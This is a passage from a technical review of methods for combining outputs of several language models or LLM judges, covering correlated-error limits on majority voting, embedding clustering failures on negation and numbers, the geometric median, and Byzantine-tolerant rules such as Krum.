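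The reported figures don't match that formula either. At p = 0.05, the formula gives 33 errors per million for nine runs and 1.0 for 13 runs, but the paper reports 80 and 3.4. The 3.4 figure is the Six Sigma target itself. The evidence for it is therefore a calculation that assumes independence and contains an arithmetic error.

The calculation also assumes that every step gets all 13 runs, but the system stops after five if three of them agree, since three out of five is 60%. If those three are wrong in the same way, the system accepts their answer. Three or more of five independent runs are wrong on about 1,160 steps per million. On yes-or-no questions, wrong answers always coincide, so the extra runs cannot bring the error rate below that. Patel and colleagues write elsewhere that a 3–2 split does trigger more runs. Even then, the system would accept wrong majorities of 4–1 or 5–0 on about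 30 steps per million. On questions with many possible answers, independent errors would coincide less often, so fewer would get through.

### How much correlation the system can tolerate

Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. They give the bound

error rate of the system ≤ ρp + (1 − ρ)P,

where p is the error rate of a single run and P is the error rate of an independent majority. The right-hand side is the error rate in the common-cause model, where all runs copy a single draw with probability ρ. They conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99.

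The bound leads to a very different conclusion. For it to stay at or below a target t, we need P + ρ(p − P) ≤ t, and therefore

ρ ≤ (t − P) / (p − P).

With 13 runs and p = 0.05, P is about 1.0 per million and the target t is 3.4 per million. The largest tolerable ρ is then 0.0000024 / 0.05, or about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues instead use (p − t) / (p − P), which is one minus the correct limit. This is the smallest tolerable value of 1 − ρ, the probability that the runs are independent, but they read it as the largest tolerable ρ. Their example has 11 runs, for which P is 5.8 per million, so it misses the target even with no correlation.

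The paper also reports that ρ is 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 after varying the randomness of sampling, and about 0.08 between different model families. Putting these values into the paper's bound gives the following error rates.

| ρ | Errors per million, 5 runs | Errors per million, 13 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,160 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 5,070 | 4,000 |
| 0.18 | 9,950 | 9,000 |
| 0.42 | 21,700 | 21,000 |

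At ρ = 0.08, the lowest correlation in the paper, the bound is about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the target. Going from five runs to 13 lowers the bound by about a fifth, whereas Patel and colleagues report a 324-fold improvement. Further runs would hardly help because the term ρp does not depend on the number of runs.

The voting is still useful. A rate of 4,000 per million is a twelfth of the rate for a single run, and less than half the 10,000 that the paper gives for one run of the more expensive GPT-4o. But the value of 0.08 may be optimistic, because Gorbett and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.26 between families on other tasks, which would give about 13,000 per million. The bound also holds only for all-or-nothing copying, and other kinds of dependence with the same ρ can produce lower or higher error rates.

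Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share. They say that voting failed in their tests only on tasks that were ambiguous or needed knowledge none of the models had. Without the number of failures, it is hard to judge how rare such cases were.

### When opposite answers share a cluster

The calculations so far assume that the program counts votes correctly, which means it puts answers with the same meaning in one cluster and answers with different meanings in separate clusters. Embedding models are not that precise. They are good at recognising that two texts share a topic, but a single word or number can change an answer without changing its topic.

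Suppose three instances recommend withholding a drug and two recommend giving it. If the embeddings of their answers are close enough, the program puts all five in one cluster and reports unanimous agreement. It may then return either recommendation. A system that adds runs when the vote is close will not add any, and one that treats spread across clusters as a warning sign will not detect the disagreement.

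*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed filter that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original and raises an alarm when their similarity falls below 0.60. The filter missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, which scored between 0.83 and nearly 1. In one pair, an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and one to administer it to them had a similarity of 0.96. The 15 rewrites that kept the meaning scored in almost the same range, between 0.87 and 0.99. The filter did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" turned into "should", and somewhat better on negation.

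Choosing another threshold or embedding model did not help much. Frias tried nine embedding set-ups with five thresholds from existing software, on two tasks. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, had a median of 52.5% and never exceeded 70%. Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When a reversal and a paraphrase shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase as more similar in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the texts shared, so no single value worked well. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of conditions, and one person labelled them. The texts were instructions and short statements, so error rates on models' answers could differ.

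Cao found the same weakness in a larger study of negation. In one example, the embedding model gte-base gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its own negation. At its threshold of 0.85, the Six Sigma Agent would group the sentence with its negation and leave out the paraphrase. No threshold gets both right, because any value low enough to admit the paraphrase also admits the negation. Negation can also have little effect on the similarity score of a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

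The polar bear example is worse than average. The models in Cao scored a close paraphrase higher than a negation 77% of the time. That is not enough for voting, because the program compares the similarity of each pair of answers with a threshold, and every model gave the negated sentences similarities between 0.6 and 1.

Embedding models have similar trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the basic version of the test, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which Patel and colleagues name as an example for their system, scored 52.7%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the main embedding model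 in Ontalvilla and colleagues' experiments, scored 53.7%.

This test measures whether an embedding reflects which number satisfies a condition. A program could in principle keep 20% and 5% in separate clusters even if its embeddings don't reflect which is larger. In a second measurement, more directly relevant to merging, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholding that differed only in the number, from 1 to 1,000, and compared each with the next. The similarities were close to 1, and lower when they embedded the numbers alone. An answer with a slightly wrong invoice total is therefore likely to join the cluster of correct answers if the rest of the sentence is the same.

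Better embeddings can reduce merging. Cao gave more weight to the parts of each vector that respond to negation. This raised the 77% to 82% and had a larger effect on a harder test after training on a few hundred examples. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports a significant improvement on negation tests from further training on examples of negation and hedging. Such gains need to be checked on any new source of text. Frias tried a repair that also used the number of words the texts shared. After fitting, it reached 75% balanced accuracy on one new set of texts but only 53% on another, written separately.

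### When correct answers split

A minority can win if correct answers are split into separate clusters. Suppose four of seven instances are right but explain the answer in different ways, and the other three make the same mistake in almost the same words. If the correct answers fall into clusters of two, one and one, the wrong cluster wins with three votes, even though a person reading the answers would have counted four votes to three for the correct answer.

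The way people write makes this more likely. Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement may change nearly all of its words. In Frias's material, typical reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. Raising the threshold to separate reversals from the original therefore tends to separate restatements from it too.

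Splitting correct answers across clusters can also make a system look less certain than it is. Suppose each run in the Six Sigma Agent were wrong 5% of the time, independently, and all correct answers landed in the same cluster. Fewer than three of five answers would then be correct on 0.12% of steps. If 3–2 splits also triggered extra runs, the expected figure would be 2.3%. Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of steps needed extra runs, from 8% for financial documents to 14% for contracts. Correct answers in separate clusters would explain some of this gap, but so would ambiguous steps or error rates that vary between steps, and the reported results do not separate these causes.

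Using several model families could make splitting worse, because different models may word the same answer differently, while answers from one model tend to be similar in style. A mixed pool may therefore have a lower ρ but a less accurate count of the votes. Patel and colleagues report only the lower ρ. Ontalvilla and colleagues never mix answers from different models, so their experiments cannot show the effect.

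### Grouping answers by mutual entailment

Another way to group answers is to put two in the same cluster only if each entails the other, as judged by a model trained to detect entailment or by a general language model. Differently worded answers with the same content then share a cluster. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" are kept apart despite their similar wording, as are "a 20% stake" and "a 5% stake".

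Requiring entailment in both directions is stricter than requiring similarity, so it can split answers that are both correct. "Leaves blocked the filter" entails "something blocked the filter", but not the other way round, so the two go in separate clusters although both may be correct. The method also requires more computation. Thirteen answers form 78 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 156 judgements, whereas embedding the answers takes only 13 vectors. Comparing each new answer with one member of each existing cluster reduces the number of judgements. Patel and colleagues chose embeddings partly to avoid these extra model calls.

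It is not clear whether entailment groups answers more accurately than embeddings. Azizi names it as a possible replacement but uses embeddings in the main experiments. The closest evidence comes from Frias, who replaced the filter for rewritten instructions with an entailment model. On the first set of texts, the model ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one in 83% of comparisons. On a separately written set, the figure was 53%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 71%, so the model may have been no better than chance. That set contained only 40 rewrites, and checking instructions differs from clustering answers, but the result is a reason to test an entailment model on the kind of text it will group.

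Entailment judgements can also contain shared errors. The nine judges in Kohli's study did almost exactly this task, and they leaned towards "contradiction" when people saw none. A clustering program that used such a judge would tend to separate answers that agree.

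## The geometric median of scores and embeddings

A program can combine answers by treating them as points in space and finding their centre, which requires no clustering, vote counting or similarity threshold. This suits scores best, because a judge's ratings of a text on five attributes are already the coordinates of a point in five dimensions. The geometric median is a centre that stays near a compact majority of the points, however far away the rest are.

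### Four kinds of centre

The geometric median of the points x₁, …, x_N is the point z with the smallest sum of distances to them,

Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖,

where ‖z − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances instead, so a point twice as far away counts four times as much. *Robust ℓ1 Approaches to Computing the Geometric Median* prefers the unsquared sum because it gives less weight to erroneous points far from the rest.

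Suppose four judges rate a text from 0 to 10 for accuracy and clarity. A gives (4, 3), B gives (3, 4), C gives (4, 5) and D gives (10, 4). The mean is (5.25, 4), with a higher accuracy score than A, B or C gave. The geometric median is (4, 4).

Two other rules also resist the outlier. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each attribute separately, which here also gives (4, 4). A trimmed mean discards the points farthest from the centre and averages the rest, which here means dropping D and gives (3.67, 4). Someone must decide how many points to discard, because discarding too few leaves corrupted points in and discarding too many removes sound ones.

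The coordinate-wise median can return a combination of scores that resembles none of its inputs. If three judges each divide five points among three attributes and give (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), although every judge's scores add up to five. The geometric median is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), which also adds up to five. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2015) shows that the geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the points, meaning it is a weighted average of them.

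### The Weiszfeld iteration

No general formula gives the geometric median directly, so programs approximate it. The usual method, which Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937, starts from a guess z, such as the mean. It gives each point the weight

wᵢ = 1 / ‖z − xᵢ‖

and replaces z with the weighted average Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ. It then recalculates the weights and repeats until z hardly moves. Points far from the current estimate get small weights, so the outlier loses influence as the estimate moves towards the other points.

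In the example with four judges, the clarity score stays at 4 throughout, and the accuracy score changes as follows.

| Current accuracy estimate | Weight of A and C, each | Weight of B | Weight of D | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 32.8% | 23.3% | 11.1% | 4.43 |
| 4.43 | 33.8% | 25.7% | 6.6% | 4.14 |
| 4.14 | 32.7% | 29.0% | 5.6% | 4.05 |
| 4.05 | 32.0% | 30.6% | 5.4% | 4.02 |

If an estimate lands exactly on one of the points, the distance is zero and that point's weight is undefined, so programs replace very small distances with a small fixed number. The calculation takes microseconds for a panel of judges, which is negligible next to the judges' own running time.

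Each point in effect pulls on z with the same force, whatever its distance, and the geometric median is where the pulls balance. The estimates approach (4, 4) because A and C pull in opposite directions there along the clarity axis, and B and D along the accuracy axis. If D had given 1,000 for accuracy, it would still pull in the same direction with the same force, so the geometric median would stay at (4, 4), while the mean would move to (252.75, 4).

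### Why the breakdown point is one half

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the points that someone must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. One point is enough for the mean, but the geometric median requires at least half of them.

The geometric median cannot be very far from the sound points if fewer than half of the points are corrupted. Seen from a very distant estimate, the sound points all lie in almost the same direction, so their pulls add up almost fully. The corrupted points are fewer and pull no harder, so they cannot balance the sound ones, as they would have to at the median. If half or more of the points are corrupted, an attacker can move the median to a distant place by putting them all there. This takes two corrupted judges out of three, or three out of five.

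In *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991) derived breakdown points for several kinds of estimator. One half is the highest breakdown point possible for any rule whose output shifts by the same amount when all its inputs shift. The coordinate-wise median, like the geometric median, reaches this limit.

If at least half of the points coincide, their shared location is a geometric median. Suppose k of N points lie at p, and compare p with a point z at distance D from it. Moving from p to z adds D to the distance from each of the k points. By the triangle inequality, it shortens the distance to each other point by at most D. The sum of distances therefore changes by at least

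kD − (N − k)D = (2k − N)D,

which is not negative if k is at least N/2. No point has a smaller sum than p. If k is more than N/2, every other point has a larger sum, so p is the only geometric median. When a majority of judges give identical scores, the geometric median therefore returns exactly those scores, as a majority vote would, whether or not they are correct.

Minsker's Lemma 2.1 extends this to points that lie close together without coinciding. If at least a share 1 − α of the points lies within a distance r of some point z, and α is below one half, the geometric median lies within C·r of z, where

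C = (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α).

C is 1.03 for α = 0.2, 1.34 for α = 0.4 and 3.6 for α = 0.49. To prove the lemma, Minsker supposes that the median is farther than C·r from z. The points near z then lie in a narrow cone as seen from the median. Each of them pulls towards z with more than α/(1 − α) of its force, so their combined pull towards z is more than αN. There are at most αN other points, so they cannot balance this pull.

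The lemma holds for any point z, whether or not z is the truth. Minsker then takes z to be the truth and assumes several independent estimates, each of which is probably close to it. For example, if each of 20 estimates has a 10% chance of missing by more than ε, the geometric median has at most a 0.3% chance of missing by more than 1.3ε. The 0.3% bound depends on the estimates being independent.

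A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that the error stays finite. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer comparison for training one model on n machines, f of which may send corrupted updates. It bounds the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the uncorrupted updates by κ times the variance of those updates. Apart from constants, κ is (1 + f/(n − 2f))² for both the geometric and the coordinate-wise median. For a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it is f/(n − 2f) times (1 + f/(n − 2f)), which approaches zero as f/n does. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). So when few updates are corrupted, a trimmed mean that discards the right number of values has a better guarantee than either median.

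### Panels of judges in RoPoLL

In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky of Amazon Web Services apply the geometric median to panels of language-model judges. Each judge reads the same scoring instructions and writes its scores as text. A program called a parser then extracts the numbers into a vector. If a judge refuses or writes something malformed, the parser returns zero for every attribute. These failures occurred in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where a small model, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of items.

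The paper uses the Huber contamination model from robust statistics. Judge i's scores are corrupted with probability αᵢ, in which case they can come from any distribution. Otherwise the judge is competent, and its scores scatter around the true vector y without favouring any direction. The average of the αᵢ, written α, must be below one half. The basic version also assumes that the judges are independent once y is fixed.

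If most judges share a bias, such as overrating long answers, those judges count as corrupted under the model, so α is larger than one half.

Real judges have lasting biases. On a benchmark that uses GPT-4's ratings as the reference, three Claude models rated truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than GPT-4 did, and some smaller open-weight models rated it higher by similar amounts. GPT-4's own bias could explain part of these differences, but the scores do not scatter evenly around the reference.

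In this model, the mean of N judges has the bias

(1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y),

where μᵢ is the average of judge i's corrupted scores. If μᵢ can be as far from y as an attacker likes, the bias has no limit, and adding judges does not help because the attacker can move μᵢ farther away. However, Acharya and colleagues also assume that scores lie on a fixed scale from 0 to K. If the program rejects scores outside the scale, the bias is at most αK per attribute. On a scale from 0 to 4 with 10% corruption, that is 0.4 points, which may matter but isn't unbounded.

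*RoPoLL* argues for the geometric median over the coordinate-wise median mainly with an example that the coordinate-wise median handles well. The true scores are (2.5, 2.5), and a corrupted judge gives (0, 5). Each number is a possible score, so neither looks unusual on its own, although the point as a whole is far from the others. But the coordinate-wise median doesn't need to detect the outlier. If three sound judges give (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4), adding (0, 5) produces a coordinate-wise median of (2.45, 2.55), which is less than 0.1 from the truth.

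Minsker also found that the coordinate-wise median has the better error bound when there are few dimensions. When the two medians are used to combine averages of separate groups of data, the geometric median has the better bound only with at least 165 dimensions at 90% confidence, or at least 15,806 at 99%. The judges in *RoPoLL* score at most five attributes, which is far below both thresholds.

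### What the error bound guarantees

Acharya and colleagues combine Minsker's lemma with an estimate of how many judges land near the truth. They choose a slack δ, which must be smaller than 1/2 − α, to allow for an unlucky draw of judges. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Nδ²/2), the geometric median is then within C·R of the truth. C is Minsker's constant with α + δ in place of α, and

R = σ(3.6√d + √(8 log(2(1 − α)/δ))),

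where d is the number of attributes and σ measures how widely competent scores scatter.

The bound is too loose for small panels. With five attributes scored from 0 to 4, σ = 0.8, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the bound on the error is 10.8, but no two score vectors on this scale are more than 8.9 apart. Acharya and colleagues note that they did not optimise the constants. Since δ is below one half, the bound is guaranteed with a probability of at most 31% for a panel of three, even if the judges are independent. With δ = 0.2, reaching 95% takes 150 judges.

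Minsker's lemma is more useful on its own. If three independent judges are each corrupted 10% of the time, at least two are uncorrupted in 97.2% of cases. The median is then at most 1.15 times as far from the truth as the farther of those two judges, by the lemma with α = 1/3.

The paper also proves a lower bound. For some distribution of scores that the model allows, any aggregation rule has an average error of at least a constant times

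σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)).

The first term reflects ordinary noise and shrinks as the panel grows. The second term remains because corrupted scores can make two different true values produce the same distribution of scores. With normally distributed noise and 20% corruption, this can happen when the true values are up to 0.64σ apart. No rule can distinguish two values that far apart, so any rule's estimate will be off by at least 0.32σ on average for one of them, however many judges there are.

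The conference abstract of *RoPoLL* claims that the geometric median's error shrinks in proportion to √(d/N). The full paper says an earlier theorem to that effect is incorrect, and its own upper bound does not shrink as judges are added. It also states that Tukey's halfspace median combines the best possible second term with a breakdown point of one half, though it is too slow to compute in many dimensions. But Donoho and Gasko's *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (1992) gives the halfspace median a breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1), rising to as much as one third for symmetric data, so it tolerates less corruption than the geometric median.

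### Experiments with injected corruption

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes, for 1,000 responses.
- UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 on four attributes, also for 1,000 responses.
- HelpSteer 3 records which of two responses people preferred, and by how much, as a single number. On single numbers, the geometric median is simply the ordinary median.

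They formed four panels of three from the 13 judges and replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual judges' scores with corrupted ones. They then compared the geometric median with the mean by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the reference.

| What replaced a judge's scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | RMSE up to 6.4% higher, 0.9% higher in the median case |
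| Correct scores plus unbiased noise | RMSE slightly higher |
| Zero on every attribute | Difference of at most 0.3 points |
| Mirror image of the correct scores | Difference of at most 0.3 points |
| Lowest or highest score, at random for each attribute | RMSE of 1.18 instead of 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% replaced) |
| Random values, mostly far outside the scale | RMSE of 9.2 instead of 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% replaced) |

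The last row has by far the largest difference, but a system should never average such values. A check that every score lies between 0 and 4 would reject almost all of these vectors. The geometric median did not give usable scores either, since its RMSE of 9.2 is more than twice the width of the scale. When 40% of scores are corrupted independently, 35% of items have at least two corrupted judges out of three, which is more than the geometric median can tolerate.

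With random extremes, the panel of three judges that reached an RMSE of 1.18 had 38 billion parameters in total. It beat the largest single judge, Mistral-Large-3, which had an RMSE of 1.55 with 30% of its own scores replaced. A single judge has no other scores to compensate for the replaced ones, so it is fairer to compare the geometric median with the mean of the same three judges, which it improved on by 19%. The geometric median also beat the coordinate-wise median on random extremes, but the two performed similarly on the other kinds of corruption.

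Part of this advantage probably comes from items on which two of the three judges were corrupted, which make up 19% of items at a 30% corruption rate. These items are beyond the geometric median's breakdown point, so no guarantee applies, but it can still land closer to the sound judge's scores than the mean or the coordinate-wise median. Suppose the sound judge gives 2 on all five attributes, and the two corrupted vectors agree on three attributes and differ on the other two. The geometric median is then 1.8 points from the sound judge's vector, compared with 2.3 for the mean and 3.5 for the coordinate-wise median.

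The coincidence result hurts the geometric median when the corrupted scores are zeros. If two of three judges return all zeros, the geometric median is exactly zero on every attribute, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way there. Suppose the true score on one attribute is 3 and the uncorrupted judges always give it exactly. When 30% of scores are zeros, the mean has an RMSE of 1.20 and the geometric median 1.39. In this simplified case, the median is better when less than one score in six is corrupted, and the mean is better above that rate. Real judges are noisy, which makes the difference less clear and may explain why Acharya and colleagues found only small differences.

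In the test with unbiased noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, all three rules unexpectedly became more accurate as more real scores were replaced. The real judges' errors must therefore have harmed the combined score more than independent noise of that size did.

### Whether judges shared the corruption

In every experiment, Acharya and colleagues corrupted the scores of individual judges on individual items, so one judge's failure did not make another's more likely. Two judges could still fail on the same item by chance, and when the corruption replaced their scores with zeros or mirrored them, both gave the same wrong vector. But no experiment included a common cause of failure, such as a misleading passage that several judges overrate. If a common cause had led all three judges to give the same vector, both the mean and the geometric median would have returned it.

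The only shared errors were the judges' own. In the runs without injected corruption, these were the main errors left to correct, and the geometric median did no better than the mean and typically did slightly worse.

### The guarantee for correlated judges

Acharya and colleagues extend their bound to judges whose errors are correlated. Here a judge errs if its score vector lies farther than a chosen radius from the reference, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors in this sense. (The paper writes γ and calculates it from the matching indicators of success, which gives the same value.) The bound on the distance stays the same, but it now holds with probability at least

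1 − 1/(δ² n_eff),

where n_eff is the effective number of votes.

The factor 1/δ² comes from Chebyshev's inequality. The number of judges within the radius has variance at most N²/(4n_eff), and the proof allows half of the slack, δ/2, for chance variation in this number. The probability of a larger shortfall is therefore at most N²/(4n_eff) divided by (δN/2)², which is 1/(δ² n_eff).

Because δ must be below one half, 1/δ² is greater than 4. The formula therefore gives a probability above zero only if n_eff is greater than 4, even if no judge is ever corrupted. With α = 0.1, n_eff must exceed 6.25, and with α = 0.3 it must exceed 25.

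Acharya and colleagues measured correlations (ρ) of 0.45 to 0.53 on HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback, which give their panels of three an n_eff of about 1.5. Since n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, it would stay near 2 even with an unlimited number of such judges. The bound can apply only if ρ is below one quarter, so it guarantees nothing for these judges, whatever the size of the panel.

The paper acknowledges that the bound fails for its panels of three, and suggests that it would be informative for 10 to 30 judges with ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2. But a slack of δ = 0.2 requires an n_eff above 25, and n_eff cannot exceed 5 when ρ = 0.2.

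The geometric median can still work when the guarantee is empty. The limit of 4 comes partly from the way the proof divides the slack. For three judges, we can again use Minsker's lemma directly. If at least two of their vectors lie within 4.0 of the reference, the median lies within 4.6 of it. On HelpSteer 2, about 90% of the judges' vectors lay within 4.0 of the reference, and ρ for that radius was 0.47.

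Suppose each of the three judges misses the radius 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, two or more judges would miss it on 2.8% of items. With ρ = 0.47 between every pair, the figure is between 5.2% and 14.8%, depending on how often all three miss together, so the lemma fails to apply roughly two to five times as often. Even when it does apply, an error of 4.6 is large on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 8.9.

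The case for using the geometric median on real panels therefore rests on the experiments rather than the correlated-judge bound. The experiments support using it when a minority of judges fail separately and badly, but they give no evidence that it corrects shared errors.

### From scores to text embeddings

The same calculation works on embeddings of free-text answers. Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a range where Minsker's comparison favours the geometric median at 90% confidence but the coordinate-wise median at 99%. A clearer advantage of the geometric median is that it depends only on the distances between the points. The coordinate-wise median can shift relative to the points when the whole set is rotated, which is a drawback for embeddings because their individual axes usually have no clear meaning.

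The geometric median of several embeddings is usually not the embedding of any of the answers, and there is no general way to turn it back into text. A system can instead return the answer whose embedding is nearest to the median, or the medoid, which is the answer whose embedding has the smallest total distance to all the others. Both are selection rules, unlike the geometric median of scores.

Minsker describes another rule, from earlier work by Nemirovski and Yudin, that returns one of its inputs. The rule fixes a distance ε and selects any answer that has more than half of all the answers, counting itself, within 2ε. If more than half of the answers lie within ε of the correct point, the selected answer lies within 3ε of it, because any two majorities share at least one answer. That shared answer is within 2ε of the selected answer and within ε of the correct point.

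Being within 3ε of the truth limits how wrong a score can be, but an embedding can be close to the truth and still represent a wrong answer. In Frias's tests, an instruction to withhold a drug and one to administer it had a similarity of 0.96, while some faithful rewrites had a similarity of only 0.87 to the original. For vectors of length 1, distance is √(2 − 2 × similarity), so the reversed instruction was 0.28 from the original and those rewrites were 0.51 from it. To include such rewrites, ε would have to be about 0.51, which makes 3ε 1.53. Two vectors with a similarity of 0 are only 1.41 apart, so the guarantee would hold even for an answer on a different subject.

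The medoid can also be an answer that few instances gave. Suppose two instances blame a blocked filter for a pump failure, two blame an overheated motor, and one says it could be either. The answers in each pair have identical embeddings, the similarity between the pairs is 0.60, and the undecided answer has a similarity of 0.85 to each of the others. The undecided answer is the medoid because its total distance to the other four is 2.19, while the total for each of the others is 2.34. This is reasonable if the cause really is unclear. If the filter was blocked, the medoid is less useful than either of the specific answers that a vote would have returned, though one of those is wrong.

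There is little evidence on how well these rules work for free text. Ontalvilla and colleagues ran the most relevant test, of the solution nearest the overall centre, but they used one model's answers at a time. Their test therefore does not show how well a central answer works when different models share an error.

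## Byzantine-resistant selection among model outputs

Byzantine-resistant methods assume that at most f participants fail at once. Under that assumption, their guarantees hold whatever the failed participants output, even if they cooperate to do damage. Designers of language-model systems have taken these methods from protocols that keep several computers in agreement and from the training of one model on many machines.

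### Why agreement can take 3f + 1 computers

Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating f traitors with unsigned messages requires at least 3f + 1 participants. Their proof starts with three generals, one of whom is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

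The same argument rules out 3f generals with f traitors, since each of the three generals can stand for f generals in the larger group. Four generals can tolerate one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants takes the majority of the order he received and the two orders that the others report. If the commander is loyal, at most one of these three orders is false. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same decision.

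When no participant can send different answers to different recipients undetected, 2f + 1 participants are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, because the f + 1 sound answers outvote the f faulty ones. This condition holds if one trusted program reads all the answers. It also holds if participants sign their messages and messages arrive within a known time, because a participant that sends conflicting messages has signed both.

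Neither condition ensures that the agreed answer is correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that voting relies on all the nonfaulty processors producing the same output, which is a reasonable assumption for copies of an ordinary program given the same input. They also argue that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That argument doesn't carry over to a factual question, where one of the two answers is wrong however the votes divide.

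*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents following prompts can fail to agree even when there are more than enough of them to satisfy the 3f + 1 condition. Adding a classical filter, which discards extreme values before each update, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

### Krum step by step

When many machines train one model, each machine, or worker, uses its share of the data to calculate a gradient, a vector that indicates how to change the model's parameters. A server then combines the gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the server averages them, one faulty worker that knows the other workers' gradients can make the average equal any vector.

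If the server instead selects the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, two faulty workers can make it select a faulty vector. Suppose four sound workers send 0, 1, 2 and 3, one faulty worker sends 100, and the other sends 21.2, which is the mean of all six values. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects 21.2.

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to ignore distant vectors. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. For n outputs, it works as follows:

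1. Choose f so that n > 2f + 2.
2. Calculate the squared distance from each output to every other output.
3. For each output, add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is its score.
4. Return the output with the lowest score. If there is a tie, return the one from the lowest-numbered worker.

Suppose seven outputs lie on a line. The four correct outputs are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the three wrong ones are all at 10.

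| Position | Score with f = 2 (three neighbours) | Score with f = 3 (two neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 10 (each of three) | 0 + 0 + 49 = 49 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

With f = 2, the outputs at 1 and 2 tie for the lowest score, and Krum returns one of them. The guarantee does not cover this case, because three outputs are wrong and it holds for at most two. Krum still succeeds because each wrong output has only two other wrong outputs near it, so its third-nearest neighbour is far away, which raises its score.

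Setting f = 3 breaks Krum's condition n > 2f + 2, which requires at least nine outputs to tolerate three faults, and a wrong output wins with a score of zero. Identical wrong outputs score zero once there are n − f − 1 of them, which is four with f = 2 but only three with f = 3. Raising f therefore makes it easier for a small, tight group to win, even though it seems more cautious.

The condition works because it forces a winning output to be close to sound ones. Each sound output's score omits f + 1 other outputs, and at least one of these must be sound. Any faulty neighbour counted in the score is therefore no farther away than some sound output. For a faulty output, at most f − 1 of the other outputs are faulty, so its neighbours must include at least two sound ones. It can get a low score only by lying near them.

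Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that the sound vectors are independent draws from one distribution centred on the truth, but allows the faulty vectors to depend on anything, including the sound vectors. Under these assumptions, with n = 7 and f = 2, Krum's expected output lies within about 7.3 times the typical distance between a sound vector and the truth. The bound is loose, but the independence assumption is the larger obstacle for language models. The assumption is reasonable in training, where each worker draws its own random sample of data, but models that answer the same question have no comparable source of independence.

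Krum selects one of its inputs, so a system can apply it to embeddings of the answers and still return a readable answer. However, an answer that says the opposite of the correct one may be among the correct answer's nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and this weakness also affects Krum.

The system must also choose f in advance. A NeurIPS reviewer of the Krum paper asked how anyone would know the number of adversaries. The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and biases in local datasets, as well as attackers, among the causes of failure. A bias in data that all the workers share affects every vector instead of just one.

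Allouah and colleagues use a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour and requires only n > 2f. For the seven outputs above, this version counts three neighbours when f = 3, so the scores are those in the f = 2 column and a right output wins.

### MultiKrum and its robustness proof

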